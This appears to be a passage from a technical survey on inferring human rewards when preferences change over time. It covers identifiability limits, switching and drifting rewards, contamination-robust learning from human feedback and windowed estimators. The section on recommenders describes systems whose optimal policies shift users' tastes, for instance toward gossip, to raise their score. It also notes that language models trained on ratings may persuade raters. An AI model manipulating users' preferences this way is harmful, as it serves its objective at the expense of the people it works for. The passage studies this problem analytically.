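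Sheng and colleagues use a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of everything so far, to estimate at each step the probability that an animal is pursuing each of a few goals. Each goal has its own reward function. With three goals, the method found reward functions that correspond to seeking water, going home and exploring. It predicted held-out behaviour better than an earlier method that expands the state with recent history (log-likelihood −0.65 against −0.73). In a simulated grid, each barrier an agent met made it more likely to give up, and the inferred probabilities followed this hidden build-up of frustration.

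The method's assumptions limit it substantially. The analyst has to decide how many goals there are, and the fit kept improving as Sheng and colleagues allowed more. They chose three partly because the gains levelled off from four onward. The model also assumes that an animal pursuing a goal plans as if it will pursue that goal forever, so it can't represent an animal that anticipates a change of goal. Finally, the method returns several reward functions, so anyone who needs a single one still has to choose among them.

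An analyst may be able to detect that information is missing even if nobody recorded it. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose fitting a distribution of rewards to each option instead of a single number. They tested this on comparisons of chatbot responses, half of which annotators had judged for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. In one version of the method, the text of the responses explained 89 per cent of the variation in reward for the helpfulness half and 77 per cent for the harmlessness half. When they combined the halves without labelling them, the figure fell to 53 per cent.

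This would not help with the diner's comparisons. Each one is equally likely to go either way, which is consistent with equal average rewards and any amount of variation, so an analyst could not tell her from someone who is indifferent. To find her phases, the analyst would have to question her repeatedly and record the dates. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) makes a similar case for studying moral preferences over time, since a single session cannot show whether they are stable.

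### Change without a limit

Even a complete, dated record of behaviour determines little if the reward may change at every step. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show this for the maximal-causal-entropy model over a fixed number of steps. Let π_t be the person's policy at step t, and suppose it always gives every action some chance. Choose any number v_t(s) for each state at each step, except at the end, where a known final reward sets it. The reward functions

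R_t(s, a) = α log π_t(a | s) + v_t(s) − γ E[v_{t+1}(S')]

then produce exactly the observed behaviour. In a grid with 25 states, five actions and 50 steps, the algorithm has 6,250 rewards to infer, but the behaviour fixes only 5,000 of them. The other 1,250 can take any value.

If the reward is constant, this freedom is mostly potential shaping, which never affects the ranking of policies. But the freedom does affect the ranking when someone treats one date's reward as permanent. For example, suppose that being at the seaside on Saturday has reward x for a person and that travelling there on Friday has reward −0.9x. With γ = 0.9, she is indifferent about the trip whatever x is. By Saturday she is either there or not, so her choices that day give no information about x. A machine that treated Saturday's reward as permanent would keep her at the seaside if x = 1 and away from it if x = −1.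 She behaves identically in both cases, so, as with a wrong discount factor, any estimate is at least 0.5 from one of the two rewards.

This application of the formula is new. The problem is worse when data are pooled over time. Suppose someone chooses A on 60 per cent of 100 days, so the algorithm infers θ = 0.41. Her θ today could be −5, a strong preference for B, if it was 0.43 on each of the other 99 days. Once the current period is a small enough share of the data, any current reward is compatible with the same pooled behaviour. The true reward could then be the exact opposite of any estimate, so the only valid bound on the distance between them is its maximum, 1.

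### Few switches or shared features

Any guarantee therefore needs a restriction on how rewards at different times are related. One such restriction limits the total amount of change. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* uses two others, both for the maximal-causal-entropy model with known dynamics.

The first is that the reward switches as few times as possible. The algorithm works backwards from the end of the record, dividing it into stretches that are each as long as a single reward function can explain. A reward that explains a long stretch also explains every part of it, so making each stretch as long as possible never adds a switch. The algorithm provably finds an explanation with the fewest switches, and does so in polynomial time.

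The experiments used the grid above, with ten random sets of rewards that each changed five times. In the table, agreement measures how well the inferred periods match the true ones, from about 0 for random guesses to 1 for a perfect match.

| Demonstrations | Average switches found | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Exact policy known | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 | 0.73 |
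| 200,000 | 1.1 | 0.39 |

All the demonstrations in a row follow the same schedule of preference changes, whereas a real person goes through their changes only once. With less data, the method finds fewer switches than there were, so it comes closer to assuming fixed preferences.

The other restriction is that every reward function is a weighted sum of the same few features, and only the weights change. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) describes an earlier method of this kind for animal behaviour, dynamic inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that the weights change smoothly. The newer method does not assume this, and it infers the features as well as the weights. Finding the smallest number of features is computationally hard, so the method solves an easier approximation.

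In a test with two features, home and water, the method recovered both. The rewards it inferred also predicted behaviour in a new grid with added barriers almost as well as the true rewards did (log-likelihood −1.252, compared with −1.250). Dynamic inverse reinforcement learning scored −1.355. A method that fits one fixed reward scored −1.324, even though it was given the true features. All three methods inferred their rewards from the exact policy in the original grid, which an analyst would not normally know.

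We cannot infer either restriction from behaviour, because unrestricted rewards fit the behaviour equally well. For example, someone might change her mind ten times and still behave in a way that four changes can explain.

The strictest restriction is that the reward never changes. Cao and colleagues prove that, under this restriction, the person's policy at every step before a known deadline determines the reward up to an added constant. The proof requires that the person can reach every state and that their actions can lead to sufficiently varied paths. It also assumes that some unchanging reward fits the person's policy. Unlike pooled data, a dated record can reveal when no such reward fits.

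### Preferences that the machine changes

A system that recommends videos may change what its users like. The reward it should serve then depends partly on the reward it inferred.

Carroll and colleagues define a dynamic-reward Markov decision process for such cases. It has states and actions as usual, but the actions are the machine's. It also has a set Θ of cognitive states, which cover everything about the person that affects how they evaluate an outcome. Here θ stands for one of these cognitive states, and each has its own reward function R_θ(s, a, s'). The transition function

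τ(s', θ' | s, θ, a)

gives the joint probability of the next state and the next cognitive state. The machine's action a therefore helps to determine which reward function the person has next.

For example, suppose a user likes documentaries and dislikes gossip, but a single gossip video permanently reverses her taste.

| | Documentary | Gossip | No recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her reward at first | 2 | −3 | 0 |
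| Her reward after any gossip | −3 | 3 | 0 |

Suppose the recommender mistakenly infers the second row at first. The STARC distance between that estimate and her actual reward is almost 1. The recommender then shows her gossip, her taste changes, and the distance falls to 0. If it had correctly inferred the first row, it would have shown her documentaries, and the distance would have been 0 throughout. The two estimates are almost opposite, yet each has distance 0 from the reward she ends up with when the recommender acts on it.

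The robustness definition compares an assumed model f with an actual model g that stays the same whatever f is. Here g depends on f, because a different algorithm would have shown her different videos and left her with a different reward. A bound proved for a fixed g therefore can't help an analyst choose between algorithms.

### Which methods reward influence

Whether the recommender gets a higher total score by changing the user's taste depends on which of her reward functions scores each video. The table compares the totals for ten videos.

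| Reward function used | Ten documentaries | Ten gossip videos |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 20 | −30 |
| The one she has at each moment | 20 | 24 |
| Final | 20 | 30 |

Under the middle row, the first gossip video gives a reward of −3 and each later one gives 3. Gossip gives the higher total reward if the recommender plans for at least seven videos.

Carroll and colleagues argue that, under simplifying assumptions, each row resembles an existing way of training AI systems. Recommenders that maximise clicks over time resemble the middle row, because people click according to their tastes at that moment. Language models trained on human ratings resemble the last row, because people rate a response after it may have persuaded them. Systems that learn a reward once and then optimise it resemble the first row, and *Constructive Alignment* (2026) puts inverse reinforcement learning in the same category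 because it favours the preferences people show in early demonstrations. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), personalised assistants that adopt a user's currently inferred preferences have a related weakness, because they don't allow for later changes in the user or in society.

For the middle row, Carroll and colleagues prove a result about processes with two reward functions, deterministic transitions and an irreversible change. If the average long-run reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, every optimal policy causes the change, provided the machine plans far enough ahead. The video user example meets this condition because gossip eventually yields a reward of 3 per video, while documentaries yield 2.

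Planning less far ahead would protect her, but it doesn't work in general. A recommender that considers only the next video would start with a documentary and keep recommending them. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, however, clickbait brings more reward at first but makes users lose trust in later recommendations. A system that looks one step ahead chooses clickbait every time, while one with a longer horizon avoids it.

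Using the initial reward also protects the user here, but only because the algorithm inferred that reward before her taste changed. If the algorithm had collected its data afterwards, the same objective would keep her watching gossip.

### Modelling the influence

The strongest reply is to include the influence in the model and choose an objective that accounts for it. Carroll and colleagues propose accepting only policies that are at least as good as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. Among those, they look for a policy where any acceptable alternative that is better under some reward functions is worse under others.

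For the video user, no mix of videos passes this test, because her initial reward requires at least three documentaries for every two gossip videos and her later one requires at least as many gossip videos as documentaries. The recommender therefore has to show her nothing. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their objective can be this conservative.

It also requires the analyst to know which tastes a person could acquire, how each recommendation would affect them, and what would happen without the machine. Behaviour recorded before the machine starts work contains no examples of its influence. Carroll and colleagues assume all of this is known, and still find no objective that works well in every case.

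The numbers also don't measure whether the influence is good or bad. Suppose the documentaries were evenings of television and the gossip videos were runs with a coach. The coach would be turning someone who hates running into someone who enjoys it, and many people would approve, even though every number would be the same. Carroll and colleagues make this point by changing the story behind one of their own examples. *Constructive Alignment* goes further, arguing that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself, so someone has to decide which changes a machine may cause.

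## Theorems about contaminated and drifting data

Skalse and Abate's theorems assume that one wrong model of behaviour produced all the data. Statisticians have long studied a different problem, in which the model is right for most of the data and the rest could be anything. Other work studies how closely an estimate can track a quantity that changes over time. Both approaches seem to suit preference drift, since a late change of mind affects only part of the data and a drifting reward is a changing quantity.

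### When part of the data could be anything

A contamination model lets a fraction α of the data be arbitrary. (This α is unrelated to the entropy bonus.) In the version Peter Huber introduced in 1964, each observation comes from the assumed distribution with probability 1 − α and from some unknown distribution otherwise. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) uses Huber's name for a stricter version, in which an attacker reads the whole data set and then changes up to a fraction α of it in any way. A guarantee against such an attacker also holds when up to a fraction α of the data changes without malice, as it may when preferences drift.

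In their data, a person compares two trajectories, each a sequence of states and actions, and reports which one they prefer. Unaltered answers follow the Boltzmann formula, applied to the total reward of each trajectory. The attacker may change the answers, the trajectories or both.

To resist the attacker, the algorithm uses a trimmed likelihood. It searches for the reward parameters with the highest likelihood on the 1 − α fraction of comparisons they explain best, and ignores the rest. In practice, it alternates between keeping the comparisons that the current estimate explains best and refitting the estimate to them, stopping when the likelihood hardly improves. A planning method that also tolerates corruption then turns the inferred reward into a policy.

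The guarantees limit how far this policy's value can fall below a target policy's under the true reward. They depend on the number of steps H in a trajectory, the number of features d that describe each state and action, and how well the data cover those features. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors.

| What the data cover | Limit on the loss |
|---|---|
| Every direction in the feature space | H³ √d · α^(1 − o(1)) |
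| The directions that the target policy uses (low relative condition number) | H² d √α + H^(5/4) d^(3/4) α^(1/4) |
| The same, by another measure (bounded generalised coverage ratio) | H² d^(3/2) √α |

The exponent in the first row stands for α · exp(√log(1/α)), which is 0.46 when α is 10 per cent and 0.086 when it is 1 per cent. These are rates, which leave out constants, and the actual limits may be too loose to use. With H = 10, for instance, no policy can lose more than 20√d. If the constant were 1, the limit in the first row would fall below that only for α under about 0.15 per cent.

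Two of the assumptions are familiar. Mandal and colleagues assume that every choice probability is bounded away from 0 and 1, which limits how strong preferences can be. The analyst must also supply α, just as an analyst who relies on a limit to drift must supply that limit.

### A guarantee for the majority of the data

Suppose a person's preferences change late, so that the last 10 per cent of the data come from R_new and the rest from R_old. The contaminated fraction is then 10 per cent if the target is R_old and 90 per cent if it is R_new. No method can tolerate a fraction of one half or more, because if two rewards each produced half of the data, either could be the truth and the other the contamination. The theorem therefore covers R_old but not R_new, even when the current reward is the right target.

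In the two-option example from an earlier section, the person had θ = 4 for 90 per cent of the data and θ = −1 for the rest. An ordinary fit gives θ = 2.3. Choices of B make up 8.9 per cent of the record, and four-fifths of them date from after the change. A trimming algorithm that may ignore 10 per cent of the data drops every B choice, because those choices fit the model worst. Only choices of A remain, so the estimate rises to the largest θ the analyst permits. The algorithm has discarded all the evidence that the person now prefers B, but it has ranked the options correctly for R_old, the reward its guarantee covers.

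Dates could help distinguish a change of mind from an attack, but the algorithm starts by splitting the data at random, and the guarantee does not depend on the data's order. If the same person had changed their mind a tenth of the way through, R_new would have produced 90 per cent of the data and the theorem would have covered R_new.

Small changes are easier to accommodate, because an old choice is a problem only if the person would choose differently today. Imagine that the same random draw settles a choice under either reward. If p_k is the probability of choosing A in period k and p_T is the current one, the choice differs with probability |p_k − p_T|. The expected contamination relative to the current reward is then

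Σ_k w_k |p_k − p_T|,

where w_k is again the share of the data from period k. This derivation extends the contamination model to drift and does not come from Mandal and colleagues.

For the person whose θ fell from 1 to 0.8 halfway through the data, the formula gives a contamination of 2.1 per cent. Altering a fraction α of the choices moves the observed frequency of A by at most α, so the inferred sign is right as long as α is less than |p_T − ½|. That margin is 19 percentage points here, so the inferred ranking is correct. When θ went from 0.03 to −0.01, the contamination was 0.5 per cent, but the margin was 0.25 points and the inferred sign was wrong. Like the likelihood bound for averaged behaviour, contamination theorems can cover a small change in a reasonably strong preference but fail for people who are nearly indifferent.

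### Limiting the total change

Contamination measures how much of the data has changed and ignores how far the reward has moved. The variation budget from the earlier discussion of pooled data does the opposite. For parameters θ_t, it caps the total change

V_T = Σ ‖θ_t − θ_(t−1)‖, for t from 2 to T,

whenever it occurs. A switch from θ = 1 to θ = −1 uses 2 units of the budget on day 2 or on day 99, although the contamination relative to the current reward is very different in the two cases. A person who switches back and forth uses 2 units each time.

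Theorems with a variation budget usually bound dynamic regret, the total loss compared with having the best answer in every period. In *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, Zhang (2026) works out the smallest dynamic regret that any algorithm can guarantee in a bandit problem where the learner repeatedly picks one of K options and sees only the reward of the option it picked. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and each step counts towards the budget V according to the option whose mean reward changed most. If V is at least 1 and rewards are as noisy as that range allows, the regret over T rounds grows roughly as

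(K V T²)^(1/3),

provided that T exceeds KV. The average loss per round is then about (KV/T)^(1/3). It tends to zero when the total change stays fixed as T grows, but not when rewards keep changing at a steady rate, because V then grows in proportion to T.

The result assumes that the learner knows V. Even without noise, an algorithm that must handle every possible V can do worse than one that knows V by a factor of at least order (T/K)^(1/4), which is about 8 for K = 2 options and T = 10,000 rounds. This problem is simpler than reward inference because the learner sees rewards directly instead of inferring them from someone's choices.

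### Estimators that keep updating

*Dynamic Inverse Optimization under Drift and Shocks* (Cha, 2025) applies a variation budget to preferences that an analyst must infer. In each period, a decision-maker divides scarce resources, such as hospital beds, according to priorities θ_t. The analyst sees the allocation and the capacity limits but not the priorities.

If the priorities were θ and the allocation were optimal, no feasible adjustment could improve it. The loss ℓ_t(θ) is the squared size of the improvement that θ implies is still available, to first order. After each period the algorithm moves its estimate a short way in the direction that reduces this loss, with a step of size η_0/√t. Cha assumes that the possible priorities form a convex set of limited size, that the losses are convex and that their gradients are bounded. The algorithm then guarantees

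- static regret of order √T, relative to the best single θ in hindsight;
- dynamic regret of order √T (1 + V_T), relative to a θ that changes over time.

Static regret is a poor measure of how well a fixed estimate performs when preferences change. Suppose θ goes from 1 to −1 halfway through 10,000 periods and the loss is the squared error. The best single estimate is 0, with a loss of 1 per period, or 10,000 in total. An algorithm with low static regret may have a total loss slightly above that. With V_T = 2, the dynamic regret bound is of order 300.

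The dynamic bound is useful only if V_T grows more slowly than √T. With steady drift, V_T is proportional to T and the bound grows faster than T. The shrinking steps are part of the problem. If θ moves by v per period and the loss is the squared error, an estimate with step size η settles about v/(2η) behind θ. With η = η_0/√t, this lag is ten times as large after 10,000 periods as after 100.

A low loss also doesn't always mean an accurate estimate. Cha proves that

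‖θ − θ_t‖ ≤ ( √ℓ_t(θ) + δ_t ) / σ_min,

where δ_t limits the effect of noise and σ_min measures how strongly the allocation responds to the priorities that affect it least. If some priority hardly affects the allocation, σ_min is close to zero and the bound is very loose. The constant c in the likelihood bound has a similar role.

The evidence from simulations is mixed. When Cha quadrupled the drift in two noiseless artificial allocation problems, the average error rose from 0.90 to 1.79 in one and from 1.78 to 2.58 in the other. After the largest sudden change, the estimate took about 146 periods to recover in the first problem and had not recovered after 200 in the second. A test of the regret rate is harder to interpret because some of the printed results are inconsistent. Dividing a dynamic regret of 278.48 by √T (1 + V_T), with T = 1,600 and V_T = 0.757, gives 3.96, but the table has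 2.75.

A constant step size avoids the growing lag, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* analyses an algorithm that uses one. As other agents learn, the observer sees noisy gradients, which show the direction in which their reward increases. The algorithm uses these gradients to generate samples that fall most often where the reward is high, so the logarithm of the samples' distribution estimates the reward function. The reward function jumps at random among a finite number of possibilities, at a rate η that the algorithm doesn't know.

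The result depends on how the jump rate η compares with the step size μ. If η is much smaller than μ, the reward is effectively fixed. If the two are similar, each update follows the current reward. If η is much larger, the algorithm learns the average of the rewards, weighted by the share of time each applies. It averages correctly because gradients, unlike choice probabilities, are proportional to the reward. For the diner who turned vegetarian 40 per cent of the way through, gradients would give her true mean of 0.4 in favour of meat, whereas her pooled choices suggested the opposite.

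The theorem describes the limit as both rates go to zero, so it does not give the error for any actual step size or record length. When the rates are similar, the samples also need time to settle after each jump, and the theorem does not guarantee that they will do so before the next.

### How much history to use

A simpler way to follow a moving preference is to use only recent data. Bui and Huynh (2026), in *BECON*, study a machine that has to balance several objectives, such as speed and energy use, for a user whose priorities drift. The priorities are weights that sum to 1. At each step they move a fraction ρ of the way towards a new random set of weights. No two sets of weights are more than √2 apart, so a step changes them by at most √2 ρ. For an estimate from the last L interactions,

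expected error ≤ C/√L + √2 ρ (L + 1)/2.

The first term is statistical error, which falls as the history gets longer, and C is a constant. The second term is staleness. An interaction from ℓ steps ago is out of date by at most √2 ρℓ, so the average over the last L steps is at most √2 ρ(L + 1)/2. The best L grows as (C/ρ)^(2/3), and the bound at that L grows as C^(2/3) ρ^(1/3). With C = 1 and ρ = 0.01, the best history is 17 steps long and gives an error bound of 0.37. A history of 100 steps raises the bound to 0.81 because most of it is stale.

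Bui and Huynh prove the staleness term. They assume the statistical term, and only for fixed priorities, but their proof applies that assumption to a history in which the priorities changed. This step requires the estimate from a mixed history to be roughly an average of the estimates from its parts, which is not always true when choices are pooled.

In the simulations of drifting priorities, the complete system had the highest return on every task. Its lead over the next best method was smallest in controlling a building's energy use (7.08 against 7.03) and largest for a simulated humanoid robot (4.45 against 3.37). The system also receives a noisy report of the user's current priorities, so these results do not show how well it could infer those priorities from history alone.

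Son and colleagues' method for language models keeps all the old comparisons but gives them exponentially less weight as they age. For an estimator that averages past values, this makes the same trade-off between lag and statistical error as a window. If a comparison from ℓ periods ago has weight proportional to λ^ℓ, the average age is 1/(1 − λ), and the weighted data are equivalent to (1 + λ)/(1 − λ) equally weighted periods. At λ = 0.9, the average age is 10 periods and the data are equivalent to 19 equally weighted periods. A window of the last 19 periods also has an average age of 10, so under steady drift the two methods have the same lag and the same statistical error.

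### When the updating stops

Suppose that θ moves by v per period in one direction and that an estimator averages its values over the last L periods without noise. The estimate lags by v(L + 1)/2. If the analyst then uses it unchanged for k more periods, the error becomes

v(L + 1)/2 + vk.

For example, let a person's preference for A over B start at θ = 1 and fall by 0.01 a day. One machine updates its estimate daily using data from the previous 19 days, and another keeps its estimate from day 0.

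| Day | True θ | Updated estimate | Fixed estimate | Error of the fixed estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 200 | −1 | −0.9 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| 300 | −2 | −1.9 | 1.1 | 3.1 |

The person comes to prefer B after day 100. The updated estimate ranks the wrong option higher for nine days, from day 101 to day 109, for a total loss of 0.45 if the machine makes one choice a day. The fixed estimate ranks the wrong option higher from day 101 onwards, and its total loss by day 300 is 201. Even the updated estimate is at the maximum STARC distance for those nine days. Tracking therefore makes reversals short but does not prevent them, and they happen while the person is close to indifferent.

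A fixed estimate can lose a constant amount in every period after a single change in preferences, even if preferences must stay within a limited range and so cannot move in one direction forever. The bound of √T (1 + V_T) does not apply to a fixed estimate, because the proof relies on updating the estimate after each observation. The same is true of the history bound in Bui and Huynh. With C = 1 and ρ = 0.01, an estimate from the best 17 steps starts with an error bound of 0.37, and each step without an update adds 0.014. After 74 steps, the bound is uninformative because it exceeds √2, the greatest possible error.

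Giving less weight to old data has the same limitation, because the estimate still becomes outdated after training ends. Son and colleagues tested their models immediately after the last comparisons, so their experiments show the benefit of discounting old data but not how a model performs long after its release.

The earlier guarantee for change after data collection still applies, but only for an analyst who knows in advance how far preferences will move.

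A learner without that knowledge can instead keep checking its other options. Zhang calculates how much checking reduces the loss in a bandit without noise, where an unused option may improve once and become better by a known amount g. With two options, g = 0.1 and 10,000 rounds, a learner that never checks can lose about 1,000. If it checks often enough to lose about 10 when nothing changes, its worst loss falls to about 20, up to constant factors. A machine that acts on a fixed inferred reward is like the learner that never checks.
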